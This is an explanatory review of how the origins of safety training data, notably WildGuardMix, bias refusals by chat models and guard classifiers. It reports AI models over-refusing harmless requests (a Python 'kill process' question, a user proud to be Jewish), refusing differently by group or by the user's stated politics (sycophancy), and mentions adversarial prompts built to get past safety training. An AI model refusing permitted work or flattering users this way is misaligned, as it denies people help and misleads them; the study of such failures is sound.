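# How the Origins of Safety Training Data Bias the Refusals of Language Models

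## Guardrails, refusals and the examples they learn from

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on requests paired with good replies. They also train it to decline harmful requests, such as one for working bomb instructions. Many add a second program that screens what users type and what the assistant writes back. Both the assistant and the screening program learn what to decline from safety training data, which consists of examples that people or other models have sorted into harmful and harmless. Whoever writes and sorts the examples leaves patterns in them that have nothing to do with harm. A model can learn these patterns and then may decline harmless requests, or treat the same request differently depending on whom it concerns.

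A guardrail, in the broad sense, is any mechanism that makes a language model system decline or block content. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, use the word only for algorithms that filter the inputs and outputs of a finished model, which they distinguish from training the model itself. The broad sense suits a study of data better because developers train filters and chat models on the same prompts, so a flaw in those prompts can end up in both. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, built a collection called WildGuardMix to train a filter. The chat models in *Tulu 3* (2024) then learned from 50,000 WildGuardMix prompts in one stage of training and 26,356 in the next. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a newer family of open models, lists 38,315 WildGuardMix prompts among the fine-tuning prompts for its smaller reasoning model.

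A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked, and over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Rao and colleagues point out that refusal and harm need to be judged separately. Their example is a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A reply that gives the right command and a reply that declines to assist with violence are both harmless text, so a classifier that checks only for harm passes both and misses the over-refusal.

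### Where a system learns to refuse

The chat model gets its first lessons from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies a prompt with the reply the model ought to give, and the training procedure adjusts the model until that reply becomes more probable. For safety, the pair is a harmful prompt and a refusal. A model that saw only such pairs would learn to refuse nearly everything, so developers mix in harmless prompts with ordinary answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum:

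loss = α × (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts with answers)

The loss is a number that falls as the model gives the desired reply a higher probability, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. Leaving the safety examples out of fine-tuning lowered the safety score of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 93.1 to 74.7, while most of its other skills stayed about the same.

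In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a judge, who may be a person or another model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on these choices to give higher scores to the kind of response the judges preferred. The chat model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chat model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If the judges preferred refusals whenever a prompt mentioned drugs, the reward model would give refusals of those prompts high scores, and the chat model would learn to refuse them.

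Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it calculates how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, subtracts the same figure for the rejected response, and trains the model to increase the difference. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, describes a way to build such pairs for refusals. The model answers each harmful prompt three times. If one answer is a refusal and another complies unsafely, the refusal becomes the chosen response and the unsafe answer the rejected one.

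These stages need not contribute equally. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate for the instruction-following version was 3.0%. DPO raised it slightly, and the final version's rate was 3.9%. Nearly all of the drop in this model had therefore happened by the end of fine-tuning, but the stages differ in their data as well as their method, so these results don't isolate the effect of the method.

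The second source of refusals is the guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or not. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes such classifiers as becoming a standard layer around deployed models. The benchmark paper *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard series, which reads a prompt or a response and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Guard models learn from labeled prompts and responses, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million of them. When a guard model flags something, the surrounding software replaces the answer with a stock refusal.

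The prompts in these datasets vary in two independent ways. A prompt is harmful if answering it would help someone do what the dataset's policy counts as harm, and benign otherwise. It is vanilla if it states the request directly, and adversarial if it disguises the request, for example as role-play, in a way meant to get past safety training. A dataset needs benign adversarial prompts because without them the disguise itself would become a sign of harm.

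Rao and colleagues show how much the choice of guard model can affect users. They sent 2,000 harmful and 250 benign adversarial prompts to a chat model. Without a filter, the model complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the benign ones. When their own guard model, WildGuard, screened both prompts and responses, the system complied with 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.4% of the benign ones (one prompt). With Aegis-Guard-Defensive in place of WildGuard and the chat model unchanged, the system complied with 12.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 16.0% of the benign ones.

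### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless prompt that a guard model flags, and a false negative is a harmful prompt that it lets through. As an invented example, suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Harmless | 40 (false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |

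Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard model flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 180 of 220, or about 82%. F1, the score most guard model papers report, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is 0.86 here. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. If a guard model blocks whatever it flags, this is also its over-refusal rate.

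F1 is a poor guide to over-refusal because it does not count the 760 harmless prompts that the guard model correctly let through. If the test had 8,000 harmless prompts instead of 800, the same 5% error rate would produce 400 false positives, and F1 would drop to 0.46 even though the guard model had not changed. F1 can also hide over-refusal when a test has few harmless prompts. On a test of 200 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, a guard model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 100%.

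Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". In most guard model papers it is the harmful class, but *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses compliance. Its reported recall of 0.40 for one Llama model therefore means that the model properly answered only 40% of a set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts.

### Who wrote the prompt and who labelled it

Prompts in safety datasets have three main origins. Synthetic prompts are generated by a language model, usually following instructions about topic and style. In-the-wild prompts are ones that real users typed to a chatbot and researchers later took from the logs. Annotator-written prompts come from people paid to write them for a dataset.

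The label source, meaning whoever or whatever decided that a prompt was harmful, can differ from the prompt's author. The in-the-wild prompts in WildGuardMix came from people, but their harm labels came from OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated classifier. For Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team had several of their own language models label the unlabelled examples and vote, with a small set of human judgements as a reference (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The reply may have yet another author. Tülu 3's developers kept the WildGuardMix prompts but had GPT-4o write new responses to them. A single training example can therefore combine a person's prompt, a classifier's label and another model's refusal, and "human data" would accurately describe only the prompt.

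The source of the labels matters for measurement as well as for training, because a false-positive rate measures disagreement with whoever assigned them. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports in its error analysis that a notable portion of a guard model's apparent false positives were prompts with debatable reference labels, where the flagged content arguably deserved it.

### How a word becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes content harmful. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives the words "vulnerability" and "exploit" as examples, since they appear often in safety datasets but have many innocent uses.

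In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the word "exploit" appears in 90 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones. It is therefore 18 times as frequent in harmful prompts (9%) as in harmless ones (0.5%), and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt containing the word is harmful equal the prior odds of harm multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds here are even, so the new odds are 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. A model with no other information would be right to raise its estimate of harm whenever "exploit" appeared, and it would refuse a historian who asked how to exploit parish registers.

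Adding more harmless data, the obvious repair, barely helps if the word is as rare in the new prompts as in the old ones. Adding 1,000 such prompts doubles the harmless set to 2,000, of which 10 contain the word. The likelihood ratio is still 18 and the prior odds drop to 1 to 2, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that a prompt containing the word is harmful.

If we instead add just 85 harmless prompts that all contain the word, it appears in 90 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 90 of 1,085 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.09, and the probability of harm given the word is exactly 50%. For a prompt drawn at random from the dataset it is 48%, so the learner can now infer almost nothing from the word. Harmless prompts like these, written to resemble harmful ones, are called contrastive benign prompts.

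Real models weigh words in context and in combination rather than tallying them one by one, but researchers have found a similar effect when retraining them. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of harmful training prompts and keep the rest. For example, breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became legally opening one to fetch them. They call the remaining harmless wording, which a model comes to associate with refusing, a refusal trigger. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model whose safety training had already been removed, using harmful prompts paired with refusals plus one of two sets of harmless examples. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the model refused 99.9% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 59.2% when it was trained with 248 examples built from the triggers.

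That is still far above the 16.8% from before the fine-tuning, and a drawback was that the success rate of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Single words also can't fully explain the refusals, because the model trained with the general-purpose examples refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which presumably share few words with harmful requests.

Kim and Kim come closer to isolating the effect of a single word. They began with 256 harmful training prompts whose replies explained the danger but contained no stock refusal phrase such as "I can't help with that". They then put the phrase back only where the prompt contained a chosen keyword, about 51 prompts at a time, and tested the retrained model on 50 harmless prompts with that keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. That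 share hardly changed when the phrase was attached to any of the other four keywords. The evidence for "money" is weaker. The share of harmless "money" prompts answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the phrase was attached to a different keyword, so most of the drop has little to do with "money".

A single word can also change whether a finished model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model refused and swapped one carefully chosen word for a synonym with no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight recent models, while swapping an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. This shows that wording matters, but not which training examples made it matter, because the researchers did not retrain the models.

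Developers who know about shortcuts try to build data that blocks them. The Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that their guard model would not treat "make" as a warning sign. This pair doesn't stop the model from treating "bomb" as one, and the team told their prompt generator to include words like "bomb" and "TNT" in prompts about explosives. Unless enough harmless prompts also mention bombs, that instruction produces the same lopsided count as in the invented example.

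*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a language or script, not just a word, can become a shortcut if it appears mostly under one label, as can happen when developers treat translation as a form of attack. The length of a request may also become a shortcut. *How I Aligned Your Model* notes that its safety data, without other examples mixed in, pairs short task requests almost only with refusals.

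## What makes a refusal biased, and how it is measured

A shortcut can lead a model to refuse the wrong requests in several ways, and researchers have called at least four of them "guardrail bias." Distinguishing them matters because each requires a different test to detect, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The easiest biased refusals to recognise are those of harmless prompts that mention a group. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, declined to respond because its answer might seem discriminatory.

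Selective refusal means refusing harmful prompts about some groups but not others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) show a model refusing to produce stereotypes about Mexican people and then listing some about French people.

A guardrail may also treat the same request differently depending on who the user seems to be. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse to argue for a conservative policy if the user had said they were liberal.

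Some skew in refusals has nothing to do with groups of people. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama 2 refused a programmer's question about killing a Python process because it would not explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

Researchers measure over-refusal by counting how often a model refuses harmless prompts about each group. They measure selective refusal by counting how often it refuses harmful prompts that differ only in the group named. To test the effect of the user's identity, they keep the request fixed and change what the user says about themselves. To test the effect of an alarming word, they replace only that word in the prompt.

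Whether a high refusal rate is good depends on whether the test's prompts are harmful. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless prompts about Muslims and 5% of those about Christians, so people who ask about Muslims get worse service. If it also refuses 90% of prompts that insult Muslims and 70% of those that insult Christians, it gives Christians less protection. A single shortcut could produce both gaps, since a model that treats the word "Muslim" as a sign of harm will refuse more prompts about Muslims, whether they are harmless or insulting.

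Gaps in refusal rates between groups can be large, but they vary widely by model. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about photographs of people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person was Asian and 35.4% when the person was Black. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time when the person was Asian and 49.1% when the person was Middle Eastern. The other four models almost never refused for any group.

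### Harmful requests about 41 groups

Khorramrouz and Levy's paper first appeared in October 2025, then in the *Findings of ACL 2026* in July 2026. They took harmful requests from WildGuardMix and replaced the targeted group with a blank. They favoured short requests because longer ones tended to contain details that fitted only one group. This gave them 800 templates, such as a request for a blog post arguing that a group is unworthy of good education and health care. They filled in each template once for each of 41 groups (five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities), making 32,800 prompts.

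They sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran Gemini once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with the filter blocking only content it rated as highly likely to be unsafe. The setting made little difference.

The test prompts in this study came from WildGuardMix, which is not known to be part of these models' training data. Khorramrouz and Levy say they did not investigate where the gaps came from. Their results therefore describe how three finished models behave and don't show that WildGuardMix, or any other dataset, caused that behavior.

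| Attribute | Refused most | Refused least |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish, with Muslim also high in every model | Taoist |
| Sexual orientation | No consistent group | Heterosexual |

The models differed below the top of the table. GPT-4o also refused many requests about Chinese and Iranian people, while Llama refused many about Ethiopian and Congolese people. Replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" made no significant difference, so the result for religion does not depend on that noun.

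The researchers also tested 24 combined identities on half of the templates, which added 9,600 prompts. Adding a transgender identity to a religion or nationality often raised the refusal rate well above the rate for the religion or nationality alone. Combining "men" or "women" with a nationality or religion that had a high refusal rate usually gave a rate between those for the two identities alone, though Mexican women were the exception.

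A chi-square test compares the mix of responses across groups with the mix expected from chance alone. The p-values were below 0.001 for every combination of model and attribute except GPT-4o and gender. For that combination, the paper's main text gives p = 0.087 and its appendix gives p = 0.209. Only the appendix value matches the chi-square statistic printed beside it, but both are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

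The chi-square statistics allow a rough estimate of the size of a gap, which p-values don't give. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), is about 0.33 for gender in Llama and 0.04 in GPT-4o. Any gender gap in GPT-4o is therefore small, but it may not be zero. The test ignores that every group shared the same templates, and comparing each template with itself across groups would have been more sensitive.

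The reliability of these figures also depends on how the researchers sorted the responses. They used three categories: refusal, compliance, and partial refusal, in which the model does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or an ethical caveat. A keyword filter labeled about 72% of the responses as full refusals, and each model then classified the rest of its own responses. When two people checked a sample of 500, the automatic labels had an F1 of about 98% for full refusals but only about 55% for partial refusals and for compliance. The two people agreed on fewer than half of the partial refusals.

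The gaps in full refusals are therefore well supported, but the study provides little evidence about which groups get a disclaimer along with the insult. This limitation matters less because a partial refusal still contains the harmful text, so for most purposes it counts as compliance, and the combined share of the two can be calculated from the full refusal rate.

### When the refusal depends on the user

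Li and colleagues ran their experiments in June 2024 on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. They had ChatGPT write short self-introductions for users of different ages, genders, ethnicities, political views and football allegiances, five for each identity. Each conversation opened with one of these introductions, followed by a sensitive request. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users but not others, and sent more than 225,000 in total.

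The user's politics had the clearest effect. GPT-3.5 refused 44% of right-leaning requests from conservative users and 76% of the same requests from liberal ones. For left-leaning requests, it refused 68% from conservatives and 40% from liberals. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with views the user has expressed. The model also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often than fans of any other football team. The more conservative a team's fans are, the more the model treated a fan of that team like a declared conservative (a correlation of 0.42).

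The model refused requests for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests, more often when users were young, female or Asian-American. This result is weaker than the political one. Refusal rates for restricted information differed significantly between two sets of introductions for the same ethnicity, while those for political requests did not. Some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may therefore come from other details in the introductions. The gender comparison is also uneven, because only the women's introductions mentioned gender. Since the researchers discarded every request that the model always or never refused, their percentages overstate how much identity would matter across ordinary requests.

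The later study *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) avoids the problem of varied introductions by changing a single word in the user's self-description. Google's Gemma 3 12B was asked to complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia. Changing "White" to "Black" raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared when the instruction was in African American English and did not state the user's race. A second model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused.

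Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety filters that react to explicit identity words, but their breakdown of the responses casts doubt on this. Of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which is a reasonable reply to half a sentence. The outright refusals were also most common for the user who said he was White. The word "Black" changed how Gemma responded, but it may not have triggered a safety filter.

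Some differences in refusal rates between users are easier to defend than others. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B answer a survey about abortion in the role of women from different backgrounds. The model refused for 60.0% of the characters aged 15 to 18 and 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24, and some of its refusals explained that the request involved a minor. A developer could reasonably want a model to refuse for that reason. The gap between very religious characters (42.6%) and somewhat religious ones (7.8%) is harder to justify.

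A lower refusal rate is not always better for the person concerned. *Hearsay* (2026) asked models to diagnose patients from medical images that were not attached. Refusing was the right response because any diagnosis had to be made up, so patients who got fewer refusals got more false diagnoses. For skin images, whether Anthropic's Claude refused depended almost entirely on how the prompt described the patient, with a Cramér's V of 0.92. For GPT-5.4, the figure was between 0.21 and 0.40, depending on the type of image.

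### How a test set can create a bias

A comparison between groups is fair only if the prompts about each group are otherwise alike. If they differ in other ways, a model can look biased even when the group has no effect on its refusals.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 5% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. A test contains 100 prompts about group A, of which 80 are toxic, and 100 about group B, of which 20 are toxic. The model will refuse 73% of the prompts about group A (72 toxic and 1 benign) and 22% of those about group B (18 toxic and 4 benign). The 51-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of toxic prompts in the test.

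Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same toxic share as the whole test:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts × toxic share of the whole test) + (refusal rate on the group's benign prompts × benign share of the whole test)

Half of all the prompts in the example are toxic, so both groups have an adjusted rate of 47.5% and the gap vanishes.

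The researchers then subtract the adjusted rate from the observed one and call the result Δ. With a little algebra, this becomes:

Δ = (toxic share of the group's prompts − toxic share of the whole test) × (refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts − refusal rate on its benign prompts)

For group A, this is 0.3 × 0.85, or 25.5 points. Δ therefore measures how much the make-up of the test distorts a group's refusal rate. The heading of the paper's results table describes a positive Δ as over-protection of the group. This is a mistake, because the model in the example treats both groups identically, yet group A still has a large positive Δ.

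In practice, the distortion was small. Al Hasan and Biswas applied the correction to ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 machine-generated texts about 13 groups, almost exactly half of them toxic. The largest Δ in their table is 1.16 points, for prompts about physical disability in Llama 3 8B. (They report 2.16 points for Teuken in the text, but the largest value for that model in the table is 0.88.) The balance of toxic and benign prompts explains very little of the differences between groups on this test. It cannot explain any differences among benign prompts, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% overall.

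The same audit covered 21 open models on four test sets. Across the models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones, which is evidence that a model doesn't have to over-refuse to be safe. On a test called OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and answered 0.30% of harmful ones unsafely, while DeepSeek-R1 7B refused 0.26% and answered 29.71% unsafely. Qwen 2.5 7B had low rates of both, at 0.80% and 0.16%.

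The audit has much weaker evidence for another of its conclusions, that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. This conclusion rests largely on one model, Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of the toxic prompts about mental disability. DeepSeek-R1 7B had its lowest rate of unsafe answers, 0.05%, on those same prompts. Unsafe answers were also hard to judge. The two models that Al Hasan and Biswas used to label the responses agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on harmful compliance (0.36).

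Balancing toxic and benign prompts is not always enough, because some harmless prompts are harder to classify than others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (November 2026) show how this can mislead. They asked four recent models to label short test sentences from HateCheck as hateful or not, a task closer to a guard model's work than to a chat model's refusals. One of the four, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group.

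But HateCheck does not contain the same kinds of statements for every group. Only some groups have statements with reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group use for themselves. Such statements accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 errors on Black people. Adjusting for the share of hateful statements would not have revealed this, since all 13 statements were non-hateful.

To remove the problem, Wang and Song used 421 templates that HateCheck repeats word for word for all seven of its groups. They calculated a group's excess error by subtracting the average error for the other six groups from that group's error on each template, then averaging the differences over all the templates. GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). A real gap may remain, but it is smaller than in the raw figures and depends on a handful of the 96 non-hateful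 templates.

The errors on reclaimed slurs still matter to the people whose language GLM flags, but they need a different fix. A model that makes these errors would need examples of reclaimed slurs, and adding more harmless sentences that mention Black people would probably do little to help.

Keeping the wording the same across groups did not remove every gap. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps narrowed to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but changes this small could be due to chance.

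### Refusals that hide a preference

Refusals can also distort measurements of other biases. In many bias tests, a model is given a description and has to pick which of several people fits it best, with "cannot be determined" counted as a fair answer. A model that refuses every question will get an excellent score, whatever associations it has learned.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, built a benchmark to measure the biases that these refusals hide. It combines 30 descriptions, such as "a strong job candidate", "a healthcare scammer" and a person who drinks water, with 16 categories such as religion and nationality. Each combination is phrased in ten ways, for a total of 4,800 questions, and the model must choose one of ten groups. Llama 2 13B named a group for only about 18% of the questions, and the researchers count the other 82% as refusals. They then altered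 the models' internal activity to make the models refuse less often, and recorded which groups the models chose. All ten models departed significantly from an even spread across groups, and one Qwen model picked Muslims disproportionately often when the question concerned terrorism.

These results show that a low bias score can reflect a guardrail rather than an absence of bias. They are less informative about the strength of the hidden preferences, because a model forced to name someone may turn a very slight leaning into a consistent choice. The researchers also acknowledge that equal selection is not the right standard in every context.

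The alteration itself may also have changed the preferences. To check this, the researchers ran an established bias test on Llama 3.1 8B before and after the alteration and found similar scores. But the refusal rate on that test also barely changed, falling from 73% to 69%, so the check provides little evidence about questions where the alteration turned most refusals into answers.

Refusals can also distort a comparison when a model refuses more often in one condition of an experiment than in another. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes this in a version of a classic psychology experiment in which participants divide rewards between members of arbitrary groups. Giving the model either of two personas sharply reduced its refusals. The favouritism score uses only the answers that remain after refusals, so the scores with and without a persona come from differently filtered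 samples. A difference between them does not necessarily mean that the persona changed the model's favouritism.

### Is it biased to refuse more insults aimed at persecuted groups?

The term "selective refusal bias" implies that a guardrail should refuse equally for all groups, which is the usual assumption in the field. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat ignoring group differences as fair. But a developer might want a chatbot to be stricter about insults to Jewish people than about insults to Canadians, and this isn't obviously a fault.

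The argument for calling unequal refusals a bias is that nobody has a good reason to need an essay on why some nationality doesn't deserve health care, so users lose very little if a model refuses to write it about anyone. A French child whose classmates mock them with a generated text is not hurt any less because French people aren't persecuted as a group. Giving persecuted groups extra protection would also require identifying them, and which groups are persecuted depends on the place. Christians are a large majority in Brazil and a vulnerable minority in Pakistan, and a chatbot usually has no way to determine where its text will end up. Khorramrouz and Levy conclude that guardrails should respond to a request's content and intent, not to the group it names.

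Unequal refusal rates can be defended on the grounds that the same content harms some groups more than others. Wang and colleagues, drawing on work in law and philosophy, argue that assuming a Muslim person is a terrorist is more harmful than assuming the same of an atheist, because the first assumption matches an existing stereotype. A developer who accepts this could apply one limit on expected harm to every request. The same joke would then exceed the limit for some groups but not others, so refusal rates would differ even though the standard was identical. Equalizing the rates would mean either allowing jokes that do real damage to some people or refusing mild ones about men and Canadians, which is over-refusal.

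Under both arguments, a model should answer harmless prompts about a group and refuse requests that would seriously harm any target, since those exceed any sensible limit on harm. The arguments differ on borderline requests, where the group targeted can determine whether the model should refuse. Wang and colleagues defend considering relative harm partly because online platforms seldom simply choose whether to keep or remove a post, and more often decide how far to escalate it. A chatbot's refusal is closer to a yes-or-no decision, so differences in harm should affect it only near the limit.

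Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how severe their requests were or how the severity changed with the group, so their overall gaps cannot settle the question. Some of their templates, such as the one about education and health care, are clearly over any plausible limit, so a model that complies with them for any group fails by either standard. Other templates change meaning with the target. For example, their instructions to annotators include a request for an infographic on how Pakistanis are harming the US economy. If "Pakistanis" is replaced with "Americans", the request is no longer an attack on outsiders and could even be for ordinary economic criticism.

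Whether these models follow the policy is a separate question from whether it is defensible. Their refusals do look roughly like what a harm-based policy would produce, with transgender, Jewish and Muslim people among the most refused targets and men, Americans and heterosexual people among the least. Women fit this pattern less well, since they were also among the least refused.

Some evidence also suggests that models do not reliably make the judgement such a policy needs. Wang and colleagues tested whether models recognise when a difference between groups matters, for example by asking which of two insults is more harmful or whether both are equally so. They gave each model two scores. The first, similar to recall, is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model makes the right one. The second, similar to precision, is the share of the model's distinctions that are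 correct. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on two established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new measures. Instructing models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising differences that matter.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, found that models often do better when they decide whether the group matters before answering. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on the simpler rule of equal treatment when they have to do both in one step. If that is right, unequal refusals are unlikely to come from a careful comparison of harms, because a model normally produces a refusal in one step.

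A learned association between identity terms and refusing would produce a similar ranking, but unlike a harm-based policy, it should also make a model refuse harmless prompts about the top-ranked groups more often. Al Hasan and Biswas found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused benign prompts about Jewish people at the highest rate. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Khorramrouz and Levy found that harmful requests about Jewish and Muslim people had the highest refusal rates of any religion. A policy of protecting Jewish people from insults would not call for refusing a user who is proud to be Jewish, but the two results are suggestive at best because they come from different model sizes and different prompts.

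## What WildGuardMix contains and who labelled it

WildGuardMix is one of the few safety datasets that outsiders can search for a link between identity terms and harm, because Rao and colleagues released it along with WildGuard, the guard model they trained on it. Only two of the ten existing moderation tools they compared with WildGuard had public training data.

The training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. The table shows how the counts in the paper add up to this total.

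| Part of the training set | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts with a response (17,821 prompts × 2) | 35,642 | 41.1% |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 36,237 | 41.8% |
| Complex-response items (1,167 × 3) | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| All synthetic items | 75,380 | 86.9% |
| Annotator-written prompts | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| In-the-wild prompts | 1,888 | 2.2% |
| Total | 86,759 | 100% |

Each of the 17,821 prompts in the first row appears twice, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. GPT-4 wrote the complex responses to resemble ones that an early version of the guard model had misclassified, such as helpful answers that begin with a warning.

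In the version of the paper from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the counts of synthetic data in a chart add up to 76,899, about 1,500 more than those in the text. Rao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The chart and the text agree on the other two parts, and the shares hardly change whichever total is right.

The table counts items, so the doubling in the first row makes the synthetic share larger than it would be if each prompt counted once. People wrote 11,379 of the prompts, which is 13% of the items, or 16% to 17% of the distinct prompts if the second row doesn't repeat prompts from the first.

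Two later papers describe the mix incorrectly. Khorramrouz and Levy give 11% for in-the-wild data and 2% for annotator-written data, but the two figures should be swapped. The error doesn't affect the refusal rates they report, but it makes real users' share of the data look five times as large as it is. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, describe WildGuardMix as a merger of existing safety datasets and real user queries, with labels that people verified or corrected. But existing collections supplied only 13% of the training items, and people are reported to have checked the labels of only 500 sampled training items.

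### Who decided what was harmful

Each synthetic prompt's intended label came from the instruction used to generate it, so a prompt counted as harmful if the instruction was to write a harmful request. For items with responses from open models, GPT-4 then judged whether the prompt and the response were harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The researchers reclassified items when these judgments did not match the intended labels. They considered this check unnecessary for the complex-response items, so those labels depend on GPT-4 having followed its instructions.

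The paper prints the questions GPT-4 answered when it classified an exchange. For prompt harm, GPT-4 was asked whether the request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies". It had to decide which policies were reasonable, so the label "harmful" is close to a record of what GPT-4 thought an assistant should refuse. If GPT-4 was too cautious about a topic, harmless prompts on that topic would be labelled harmful, and a guard model trained on those labels would learn the same caution.

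GPT-4 also assigned the harm labels for the 9,491 annotator-written prompts. A third of these prompts (3,099) come from AegisSafetyTrain, the training split of an Nvidia safety dataset that people had already labelled by hand, and GPT-4's labels appear to have replaced theirs.

The researchers used OpenAI's Moderation API to label the 1,888 in-the-wild prompts. In their own tests, the API was much worse than GPT-4 at detecting harm as they defined it, with an F1 for prompt harm of 12.1% on the WildGuardMix test set, compared with GPT-4's 87.9%. That set had 810 harmful and 946 harmless prompts, so an F1 of 12.1% means the API detected at most 14% of the harmful ones.

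Part of the gap comes from a difference in policy. OpenAI's own moderation test, on which the API's F1 was 79.0%, covers content such as hate, violence, sexual material and self-harm. WildGuardMix also counts misinformation, copyright violations and leaks of private information as harmful. A request for a misleading news story could therefore be labelled harmful if GPT-4 wrote it but harmless if a real user did.

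The test set is the only part in which three people labelled each item. The researchers recruited these annotators through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and kept those who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. The annotators worked from written definitions of harm, which GPT-4 was not given. These covered discriminatory or explicit language, malicious uses, misinformation, privacy and anything else harmful "by common sense".

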